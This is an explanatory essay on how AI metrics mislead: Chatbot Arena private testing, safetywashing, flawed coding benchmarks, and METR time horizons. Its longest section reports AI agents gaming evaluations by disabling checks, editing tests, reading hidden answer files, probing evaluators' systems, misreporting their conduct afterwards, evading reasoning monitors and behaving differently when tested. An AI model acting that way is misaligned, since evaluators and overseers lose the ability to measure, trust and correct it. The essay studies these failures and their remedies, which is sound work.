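1. An employee divides effort between two tasks, and the employer cannot see how.
2. The employer can measure the results of only one task, so any bonus has to depend on that task.
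3. Effort on one task makes effort on the other more costly, for example because the employee gets tired or runs out of time.
4. The employee moves effort to wherever another hour brings the greater return, so a bonus draws hours away from the unmeasured task.
5. If the unmeasured task matters enough, the employer does better with a weak bonus or a plain salary.

Suppose a safety team has 40 hours a week to divide between reducing harmful answers on a benchmark and looking for harms that no test covers. Its managers see only the benchmark work. Spending *t* hours on either task gives the team 12√*t* points of satisfaction, so one more hour adds about 6/√*t* points. Without a bonus, the team spends 20 hours on each.

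The company now offers a bonus worth 2 points for each hour of benchmark work. The team moves to 36 hours on the benchmark and 4 on the search, where an additional hour on either is worth 3 points (2 + 6/√36 and 6/√4). If *t* hours on either task prevent 10√*t* of the harmful events it targets, the benchmark work prevents 60 events, up from about 45, and the search prevents 20, down from about 45. The company can truthfully report that it prevents a third more of the harm it measures, but the total number of events prevented has fallen from 89 to 80.

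Much depends on the third step. If the search for new harms also supplied good training examples for the benchmark, a bonus for the benchmark would encourage both. A bonus can also make people work harder overall, and in this example about twelve more hours on the benchmark would make up the loss. As another remedy, Holmström and Milgrom suggest giving the tasks that are hard to measure to different people. An AI company could pay a separate group a fixed salary to look for new harms, so that nobody in it loses money by ignoring the benchmark.

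*Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) recounts how English hospitals responded in the 2000s to government targets for waiting times in emergency departments. Some hospitals cancelled scheduled operations to move staff to those departments. Others made patients wait in queues of ambulances, which was gaming because it improved the figure without getting anyone treated sooner. According to official figures, staff saw 90 per cent of patients in less than four hours, but in a survey only 69 per cent of patients said they were seen that quickly. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but probably not by enough to explain the 21-point gap.

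### Private tests on a public leaderboard

The website Chatbot Arena ranks chatbots by popular vote. A user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed chatbots and picks the better one. The website uses a statistical model to turn the votes into scores, and a chatbot with a 100-point lead over another should beat it about 64 per cent of the time. The score measures preference, not risk, but the dispute over it shows unusually clearly how developers and the institution behind a metric can shape it together.

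In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined several sources covering two million of these contests and 243 models. They found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the score of the one they preferred. Of the private versions tested between January and March 2025, they traced 27 to Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, ten to Google, and none to academic laboratories.

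Access to data was also unequal. Companies whose models appear in more contests collect more user prompts, and Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data. A single model from either company appeared in up to 34 per cent of a day's contests, while the start-up Reka's maximum was 3.3 per cent. The researchers also trained versions of one model with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70 per cent increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built to resemble the leaderboard, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Gains on other tasks were limited, which suggests that the model learned more about what does well on the Arena than about how to be generally useful.

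LMArena disputes much of this. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and that a language model marks the answers, so the experiment does not measure a gain on the real leaderboard. It says that LMArena's policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024 and that any provider may test as many versions as the platform has capacity for. It also objects to the claim that open models received only 8.8 per cent of the data, and gives 40.9 per cent. The two figures differ mostly because LMArena counts models whose weights anyone can download as open, even if they are not fully open source. Singh and colleagues give 29.7 per cent for those models and 8.9 per cent for fully open-source ones, a total of 38.6 per cent.

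The researchers acknowledge that several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. LMArena was defending its own product. Because both sides have something at stake, it helps that readers can check the central claim with a little arithmetic.

### The best of 27 equal versions

Suppose a company submits 27 equally good versions of a chatbot, so that their scores differ only by random error, whose typical size is the standard error. Each version has about a 2.3 per cent chance of scoring at least two standard errors too high. The chance that at least one of the 27 does so is 1 − 0.977²⁷, or about 46 per cent. On average, the highest score is almost exactly two standard errors above the true value.

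Singh and colleagues tested this on a small scale by submitting the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical entries would gain about 22 points on average, enough to raise its apparent win rate against an equal opponent from 50 to 53 per cent. That is a small difference in quality, but it could move a model several places in the ranking.

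LMArena replies that the two scores lie within each other's margins of error, so the difference is only noise. This is correct but doesn't answer the objection, because a company that picks the best of many scores benefits from noise. LMArena's stronger point is that the gain is small, about 11 points by its estimate after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and that it disappears as new users vote. The researchers' summaries of their simulation are inconsistent, giving a gain of roughly 100 points from ten versions in one place and 50 points from twenty in another. The simulation's results also depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions vary. If the gain comes from luck alone, LMArena's figure is much more plausible.

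In practice, the versions differ in quality. If their true quality varies as much as the errors in their scores, about half of the winner's lead is real. This supports LMArena's claim that testing helps companies find their best models. But the programmer Simon Willison objects that the platform's reply does not address the unpublished scores. A company can see the scores of all its versions before choosing which one to release, and LMArena publishes only the released model's score.

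If a company tests more than ten versions of a model at once, LMArena has promised to mark the score as "provisional" until it has 2,000 fresh votes. Fresh votes remove the luck involved in picking the highest-scoring version, but they don't fix the unequal access to data, and readers still can't see how the rejected versions scored. Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every score permanently and suggest a limit of three private versions at a time.

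### When a better model looks like a safer one

A company can also benefit from a safety score without doing anything about safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title word to mean presenting improvements in general ability as progress in safety, whether or not anyone means to deceive. They extracted a single measure of general ability from the results of 26 chatbots on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning. This measure accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in those results, and they then calculated its rank correlation with each safety benchmark.

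| Benchmark | What it tests | Rank correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

For comparison, ability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. A company that trained a larger model could therefore expect higher scores on ETHICS and TruthfulQA without working on ethics or truthfulness. The more capable models did worse on sycophancy, however.

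A test can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general capability. If more capable models do repeat fewer misconceptions, someone who needs correct answers should prefer them, whatever the reason. But a higher score on such a test doesn't show that safety work has improved. Ren and colleagues also warn that a low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good, since a test that produced random numbers would have one too.

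Later research suggests that how closely a safety score tracks general capability depends on the test and even on the metric. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models on four safety benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. The headline metric is F1, which combines the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right with the share of unsafe records that the model finds. F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Specificity, the share of harmless records that the model recognises as harmless, had a correlation of only 0.16. A developer using R-Judge could therefore report a number that rises with general knowledge or one that hardly does.

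A more basic flaw in the F1 score is that a program can outscore some models by always answering "unsafe". It would find every unsafe record, and because 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe, it would be right 52.7 per cent of the time. Its F1 would be 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527), or 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results, even though all five can tell safe from unsafe records to some degree. A model's ranking also depends on the benchmark. Among the 18 models that completed three of the benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B was the best at not carrying out harmful tasks on AgentHarm but had the lowest specificity on R-Judge.

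Wang and colleagues ran each model only once per benchmark. Their early results also show that small samples can mislead. The correlation between specificity and MMLU fell from 0.85 with nine models to 0.16 with twenty.

Comparisons between older and newer models also suggest that safety scores don't simply rise with ability. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared nine models with their successors in the same 40 scenarios. Five successors behaved better and four behaved worse. According to *DeepSight* (2026), several models released between May 2024 and January 2025 scored 30 to 33 per cent for resistance to manipulation, while most of those released in mid to late 2025 scored between 1 and 5 per cent. Scores partly recovered in December 2025. Safetywashing therefore remains possible, but mainly for a company that picks a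 test on which more capable models do well anyway.

### OpenAI's audits of two coding tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. A model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI selected the problems in 2024 and has used the benchmark in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities. Inaccurate scores can therefore distort a risk assessment.

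In February 2026 OpenAI abandoned the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. One hidden test required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, and this caused many correct solutions to fail.

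The 138 problems are the ones most likely to have faults, so the 59.4 per cent fault rate doesn't apply to the whole set of 500. The faulty problems number 82, or about 16 per cent of the set. A model that solved all the others would score about 84 per cent, and the best published score was already 80.9 per cent. Most further progress would have had to come from problems that a good programmer could hardly solve without inside knowledge.

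Some models seem to have had such knowledge. The problems and their solutions are public, and developers train models on public code. When OpenAI had its GPT-5 model question three others, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all three reproduced details of solutions or problem descriptions that must have been in their training data. This is called *contamination*, and it can happen without bad intent. It also makes the faulty tests worse than they look, because a model that remembers the required name can pass while one that only understands the problem fails.

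OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then audited it too. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that an automated review with a final human check classed 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks (27.4 per cent) as broken, while engineers working separately counted 249 (34.1 per cent). The company withdrew its recommendation. By then the best models passed 80.3 per cent of the tasks. Even on the lower count, only 72.6 per cent of the tasks were sound, so at least about one in eleven passes must have been on a broken task. Some broken tasks have tests so lax that incomplete solutions pass.

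OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so it has an interest in which ones survive. Its first audit looked only at problems that its own model tended to fail, so it was more likely to find faults that lower scores than faults that raise them. However, OpenAI also published evidence of contamination in its own model, and outsiders can check its examples against the public code. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. The faults are therefore probably real, though an auditor with less at stake might have found others. Publishing every question and answer, as *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* proposes, would let more people look for faults, but it would also give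 developers more test material to train on.

### Evidence that repeated use does little harm

Researchers long feared that if thousands of teams worked on one public test, its scores would become inflated even without contamination, because each team keeps whatever happens to score well. Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They followed the original procedures to build new versions of two image test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Programs that name the object in a picture were 3 to 15 percentage points less accurate on the new CIFAR-10 than on the original, and 11 to 14 points less accurate on the new ImageNet.

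But the ranking of the programs hardly changed. If teams had mainly been fitting the old test, the latest programs should have lost the most. Instead, each point gained on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were probably slightly harder and that a decade of reuse had done little damage.

The size of the test helps to explain why. ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 pictures, so at 75 per cent accuracy the standard error is about 0.2 percentage points, and the best of 1,000 equally good programs would gain only about 0.6 points by luck. On a test with 500 questions and an accuracy of 80 per cent, the standard error is 1.8 points, and the best of 27 equally good versions would gain about 3.6. Many tests of language models are closer to 500 questions than to 50,000, so the ImageNet result is only partly reassuring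 for them.

The result from Recht and colleagues does not apply to contamination, because they measured the effect of choosing programs by their test scores and did not study programs that had seen the answers. Their image programs learned from a fixed set of training pictures that was separate from the test, while language models learn from much of the public internet, which may include the test questions.

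Their result is also more reassuring for comparing systems than for checking whether one meets a fixed standard. If a test overstates the accuracy of two systems by about the same amount, a buyer can still use it to choose the better one. But a regulator who requires at least 90 per cent accuracy cannot rely on the score, because a program that scores 90 on the old test may score 78 on new pictures of the same kind.

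## AI systems that exploit the test

A company can raise a model's score by publishing only the best of many results or by training the model on the test questions. A model that can operate a computer may also raise its own score by exploiting the test as it takes it. Evaluators found several such cases in 2025, and in June 2026 one model did this so often that its testers could not reliably measure its ability.

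These cases come from *agent evaluations*, in which a language model works on a task with tools such as a command line or a web browser. For example, the agent might run a faulty program, read the error message, change a few lines and run it again, sometimes repeating this for hours. When the agent submits its work, another program scores it, usually as a pass or a fail. Evaluators can use these tests to measure skills that a list of questions would not reveal, such as finding a fault in a large program or breaking into a server.

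An agent that can run any command may be able to pass a test without solving the task, by searching the computer for an answer file, looking up the solution online or changing the program that scores it. Training can make this more likely, because developers reward agents for passing practice tasks, and an agent that passes by using a loophole gets the reward too. CAISI's *Background* reports that the testing company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked the website that hosted many of the benchmarks, performance fell by about 15 per cent.

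### Solution contamination and grader gaming

CAISI, NIST's centre for testing AI models, published a definition of this conduct in late 2025. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman say that a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how evaluators have built it, solving the task in a way that "subverts the validity of the measurement". They distinguish two kinds of cheating.

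In *solution contamination*, the agent obtains information that gives away the answer and that it would not have in the situation the test imitates. For example, an agent that has to fix an old bug in a public program might download the current version, where the bug is already fixed. Unlike contamination of the training data, this happens during the test, so it can occur even if the questions are newer than the model.

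In *grader gaming*, the agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. For example, if a bug in the code sets off an internal check, the agent might disable the check and leave the bug in place.

CAISI searched for both kinds in logs it had collected for other purposes. There were too many logs to read by hand, so it gave each one to several language models, along with the intended solution, the original score and examples of what did and did not count as cheating. Each model rated its confidence in a finding from 1 to 10, and CAISI kept findings with an average rating of at least 5, according to its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). People then checked every case in which cheating had apparently led to a pass.

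| Benchmark | Task | How agents cheated | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Find a secret string by solving a hacking puzzle | Found the string or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair a fault in real software | Read a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair a fault in real software | Disabled checks or wrote code that only suited the tests | 0.2% |
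| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Attack a server through one particular weakness | Crashed the server in another way | 4.8% |

These rates are lower bounds, since the reviewing models may have missed cases. They are also percentages of all logs, not just of passes. For instance, if agents had passed 24 per cent of their attempts at CVE-Bench, a rate of 4.8 per cent would mean that one in five passes was false.

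Models differed widely in ways the averages don't show. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI ran five models once on each of 498 tasks, and all five cases of grader gaming came from OpenAI's o4-mini. Its gaming rate was therefore 1 per cent, and a gain of one percentage point can change the ranking of models with similar scores. On CVE-Bench, several models exploited the same few tasks, which suggests that faults in those tasks mattered more than the traits of any one model.

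Unsuccessful attempts were far more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried at least once to guess the secret string on Cybench, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess was right. Five of the 14 also edited the tests that would judge their code on SWE-bench Verified, but gained nothing because the scoring system restores the original tests before running them. A lucky guess on Cybench would have counted as a pass and raised the model's score for a skill it hadn't used, though many people wouldn't call guessing cheating.

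### How often models try

In July 2026, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), defined cheating as a shortcut to a task's goal that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. AISI counted attempts to cheat, whether or not they worked. It used a language model to review everything that five models had done and reasoned in its hacking tests. All five tried to cheat, though nobody had prompted them to.

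The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1 per cent), its GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6 per cent and its GPT-5.5 in 11.4 per cent. The rates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview were 9.1 and 7.8 per cent. With 475 runs, the margin of error is about three percentage points either way. If the other models had about as many runs, the gap between GPT-5.4 and Sol could easily be due to chance, but the one between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview probably is not.

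Comparing these rates with CAISI's doesn't show that cheating has become more common. AISI's figure includes cases where an agent breaks a rule but still fails the task, while CAISI's excludes them, and the two organisations tested different models on different tasks.

In one case, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible to solve. The model kept looking for a way in and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

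AISI also asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious. The models did not reliably report their attempts, and they called the conduct wrong less than half the time. They often acknowledged the action but described it as allowed.

Some tests deliberately give AI systems a chance to cheat. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents difficult tasks and planted a clue to a forbidden shortcut in each. In one, the agent had to work out from a photograph where it was taken, and the photograph's metadata pointed to a file containing the coordinates. Trying to open the file counted as cheating, but noticing the clue did not. Averaged over ten categories of task, cheating rates for nine agents ranged from 11.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 per cent for Grok 4.7. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 46 per cent, but it cheated in every run of an office-work task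 and in only 2 per cent of board games.

AISI found no clear trend for more capable models to cheat more, and concluded that the details of a model's training matter a great deal. Five models from two companies are too few to settle this, and other results conflict. CAISI mentions research by people from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic in which more capable models generally cheated more on impossible versions of well-known tests. Phan and colleagues found that two older models cheated less than three newer ones on the same tasks, partly because the older models came across fewer of the planted clues. But UA.News reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* that one of the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest rate in tests by the start-up Gray Swan in December 2026, at 0.8 per cent, compared with 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Perhaps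 ability affects how many loopholes a model can find, and training affects how many it uses.

### One model, three time horizons

GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon* varied more than twentyfold depending on how cheating was treated. The research organisation METR introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). By contrast, a few percentage points of cheating may not matter much to someone who only wants a rough ranking.

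METR finds out how long skilled people take to complete each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software. An agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the time people need. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works, since agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

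In a simple version of the curve, the chance of success is *h*/(*h* + *t*), where *t* is the time people need for the task and *h* is the horizon. An agent with a horizon of two hours would succeed at 80 per cent of half-hour tasks, 50 per cent of two-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks. METR's curve can also vary in steepness.

METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

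| What METR did with runs that involved cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted them as failures, its usual practice | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded them | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the lowest value roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6. 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks, and 11,400 hours, the top of the interval for the middle value, is more than five years of full-time work.

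The three values come from different ways of counting cheating, and none of them is simply correct. In an invented example, an agent attempts a 16-hour task ten times. It passes twice honestly, fails three times and cheats five times. Its success rate is 20 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 40 per cent if the evaluator discards the cheating runs, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. If the simple curve were fitted to this task alone, the horizon would be 4, 11 or 37 hours respectively.

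A buyer or regulator probably wants to know how often the agent would pass if the loophole did not exist. The answer lies between 20 and 70 per cent, because the agent might have solved the task honestly in all, some or none of the five runs in which it cheated. Counting those runs as failures gives 20 per cent, which is the right figure for how often the agent completes the task within the rules but may understate what it can do. If they count as successes, the figure is 70 per cent. This overstates the agent's usefulness because real work seldom has a hidden answer file, although finding such a file may itself take skill.

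Discarding the runs is neutral only if the agent, without cheating, would have done as well in them as it did in the others. If agents cheat mainly when they are stuck, they would probably have done worse. In one case that Phan and colleagues describe, an agent went looking for a colleague's work only after a checking program had rejected seven of its own designs. For Sol, discarding runs also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for estimating a high horizon.

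The true figure could be below even 11.3 hours, because any cheating that METR failed to detect still counts as success. Two of the three values are above 16 hours, a range where METR considers its set of tasks unreliable for any model. METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement.

METR concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

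### Does gaming require intent?

When an AI model breaks the rules of a test, it is often unclear whether it understood them. *PostTrainBench* (2026) tested agents that had to train other models, and all of them wrote that they must not use the test data. One agent, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, still broke this kind of rule repeatedly on one benchmark, often without recognising what it could and could not use. AISI likewise suggests that some models may have misunderstood what they were allowed to do.

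Another case is hard to explain as a misunderstanding. Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein so that a manager could assess its abilities. It came across the location of a colleague's designs and wrote that it should not look, because using them would misrepresent its abilities, but its next command opened the file.

CAISI holds that an agent's intent doesn't affect whether a score is valid. If an agent passes by reading the answer, the score is equally wrong whether the agent misread the rules or ignored them. This seems right, and it fits the idea that gaming requires someone to try to raise the score, because an agent can try to pass a test without trying to deceive anyone. Such gaming is an adversarial failure in the terms of Goodhart's law, with the system under test as the adversary. The agent that passed airline booking tasks by doing nothing wasn't gaming the test, because it wasn't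 trying to pass.

Intent matters for predicting what an agent will do elsewhere, but the score alone can't show whether the agent misunderstood a rule or knowingly broke it. Clearer instructions should help if it misunderstood. They may not help much if it recognised the rule and went ahead anyway, which is more worrying for an office that gives the agent access to confidential files.

One objection is that "cheating" is an unfair word when nobody has stated a rule. Programmers routinely look up existing solutions, and an employer would usually be pleased if an agent did too. Phan and colleagues accept that reading an existing proof may be good service to one user and cheating in a job interview, so they describe situations in which common sense calls for independent work. They don't list prohibitions because that would test whether the agent follows instructions rather than whether it is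 honest. The disadvantage is that some of the cheating they count may reflect disagreement about what common sense requires.

### When the score is too low

A model's behaviour in a test can also make it look weaker or safer than it is. Drivers slow down when they see a police car, so an officer who measures speeds from a marked car will underestimate how fast people usually drive. A model may similarly detect signs that it is being tested, such as an artificial task or a computer with nothing else on it, and behave differently.

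Suppose an agent breaks its instructions in 5 per cent of ordinary jobs but never in a test it recognises, and it recognises four tests in five. Evaluators would measure a rate of 1 per cent, and running more tests would not bring that figure closer to 5 per cent.

A model that deliberately does worse in a test of dangerous skills would cause the same kind of error in a measure of ability, but an ability score can also be too low because the agent has poor tools or too little time, or because the test is too easy. In December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network in all 12 of its attempts at AISI's hardest hacking test. A perfect score doesn't measure how far the model's ability exceeds the test. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI described the results as showing only the model's minimum capabilities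 and thought its real ones were probably greater.

There is some evidence that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. The blogger Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's report that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra also had the lowest rate of cheating in Gray Swan's tests. The low rate may come from better training, recognising the tests or both, and the rate alone doesn't show which.

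However, recognising a test does not necessarily improve a model's conduct. Phan and colleagues found that agents which said they suspected a test of their honesty did not cheat less. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an agent may become suspicious when it finds the planted clue, which also gives it the chance to cheat. The suspicious runs may therefore include more opportunities to cheat than the others. An agent may also recognise a test without writing that it has.

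METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would detect worse conduct too. If later models misbehaved much less, METR could become more concerned, since those models might have learned to evade detection. A critic could object that, on this reasoning, no result would be reassuring. The objection is a serious one for anyone who relies on test results alone. METR answers that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to find out whether models had become more honest or better at avoiding the monitors.

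### Remedies and their costs

Evaluators can read the logs, close the loopholes or tell the agent what is not allowed. Most now do some of each.

Reading the logs works best when machines and people both do it. METR flags suspicious runs using language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review the flagged runs. A full evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that its reviewing models became more reliable once they had the intended solution and examples of acceptable conduct.

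The logs may not contain the evidence, though. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 produced no written reasoning for 87 per cent of the actions that AISI classed as cheating, and that Sol's reasoning showed no sign of cheating in 40 per cent of cases. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, no cheating has inflated its published results, but a review can't rule out cheating that it failed to detect.

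Test designers who close a loophole don't need to monitor for its use. CAISI now runs its coding tests without internet access, but in hacking tests it lets agents install software and visit approved websites. It allows this because real hackers consult manuals, and an agent without them might look less dangerous than it is. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) audits benchmarks by building exploits for them and offers a checklist for designers.

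Closing one loophole in a test can leave another open. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) let scripted attackers either change the scoring program or read the test data during training. Protecting the scoring program stopped only the first attack, and blocking access to the data stopped only the second, so evaluators needed both defences. Ordinary agents changed the scoring program in about half of their runs. Protecting it ended successful tampering but made a typical run 25 to 31 per cent longer. The experiments used small open models, so the added time may differ for leading models.

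Rules take less work, but badly written ones create new errors. CAISI's instructions for CVE-Bench used to forbid agents from using anything beyond the material provided. Taken literally, this ruled out downloading the public source code of the program under attack, which a human researcher would normally do. Agents that obeyed the rule were therefore at a disadvantage to agents that ignored it. Under the new rules, agents may download the source code but may not look up details of the weakness, and crashing the server in some other way counts as failure.

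Agents sometimes break even clear rules. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, adding a rule reduced the rate of cheating across seven agents from 60.2 to 54.0 per cent. The rate fell from 62.2 to 37.8 per cent for GPT-5.4 but rose from 51.1 to 59.4 per cent for a DeepSeek model, though that increase could be due to chance. When Phan and colleagues added a sentence such as "Don't cheat!" to their prompts, cheating often fell substantially but did not stop, and one agent cheated more after a reminder to submit its own work.

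Giving agents explicit rules makes scores on a test of ability easier to compare, because every agent knows what is allowed. But it can make the results of an honesty test too favourable, since people who give an agent ordinary work rarely list everything it must not do. The software used to run the model as an agent can also affect how often it cheats. When Phan and colleagues moved Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 from the company's own agent software to general agent software, its average rate of cheating rose from 41.6 to 96.6 per cent. A developer who reports a low rate therefore needs to say which instructions and software it used, and a buyer who changes either can't assume that the rate still holds.

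Some evaluators are turning to tasks that people have to judge. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR's new tasks are longer and more open-ended (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. People may notice a trick that a scoring program would accept, but they are slow and expensive, and they don't always agree on what counts as useful.

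## Measures used for purposes they were not built for

A library counts how often people borrow each book so that it can decide how many copies to buy. A university then uses the same counts to decide which authors on its staff to promote. The counts are accurate, nobody has borrowed a book to raise them, and they still serve the library well. But the university has no evidence that popular books contain good research.

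NIST's warning about unexpected reliance covers cases in which people take a measure that is adequate for one decision and use it for another, without evidence that it works for the second. This failure differs from gaming because nobody has to cheat, and from oversimplification because the measure may include everything its first users need.

Reynolds suggests that an evaluator check a new use of a measure by comparing the object, population, conditions, outcome and period of the original study with those the decision needs. When the measure moves from the library to the university, the object changes from a book to a person and the outcome changes from demand to quality.

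### Moving a tool between social settings

Selbst and four colleagues called a version of this mistake the *portability trap* in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019). *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) summarises the trap as failing to understand how an algorithm designed for one social setting may mislead or do harm in another.

Programmers are especially likely to reuse a measure where it doesn't fit, because reusing code is normally good practice. A program that sorts a bank's customers by surname will also sort a hospital's patients. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) argues that fairness is different, because the people involved have to settle assumptions and compromises for each system. It cites research in which practitioners found it hard to adapt ready-made fairness software, such as AIF360 and Fairlearn, to their own systems. Even advice on choosing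 a measure can fail to fit a new setting. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) offers a chart for picking a fairness measure to suit the context, but says the chart may be too prescriptive in some cases.

Taken literally, the argument would rule out every standard measure, since no two settings are identical. Some measures do work across settings. A thermometer works in both a hospital and a bakery, and physics explains why the differences between them don't matter. Measures of fairness and risk seldom have such a theory behind them, so their users need evidence from the new setting that the measure works there.

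### METR's time horizon as a forecast

METR built its time horizon measure to track how quickly AI systems improve at software and research tasks. The time horizon is the length of task at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed half the time. Thomas Kwa, one of the measure's main authors, wrote a note on its limits (METR, 2026). The numbers he considers most important are the slope of the long-run trend (a doubling every six to seven months) and the year in which that trend would reach a month of human work, or 167 working hours (2030). He considers the exact horizon of any particular model less important.

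Many people now use the chart for other purposes. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that investors study it for signs that the boom is speeding up or fading, and that AI companies try to beat one another's scores. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling the chart "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". In *METR Time Horizons*, a forecaster took the recent pace as a sign that artificial general intelligence might be about three years away, but also expected the pace to slow.

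METR's time horizon measure is too imprecise for close comparisons between models. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa says he has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 hours or 6.5, and that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10 or 20 per cent above the previous best. For Claude Opus 4.6, the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR (2026) also found that, for recent models, choosing a different reasonable curve could lower the 50 per cent horizon by up to 35 per cent and as much as double the 80 per cent horizon.

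A manager might also take a ten-hour horizon to mean that an agent can be given any job that takes less than ten hours. Kwa warns against this, because some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time. METR can't estimate a 99 per cent horizon because it would need around 300 highly varied tasks for each range of task lengths, and its January 2026 suite had 228 in total. The horizon also depends on the kind of work, and was 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer tasks than on software tasks. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* made similar objections after a high score for Claude Mythos Preview caused alarm online.

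Forecasting far into the future is also difficult because all the tasks in METR's original suite are self-contained, whereas people usually collaborate on projects that last for months. Kwa therefore says there is no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project alone or would need a manager's feedback.

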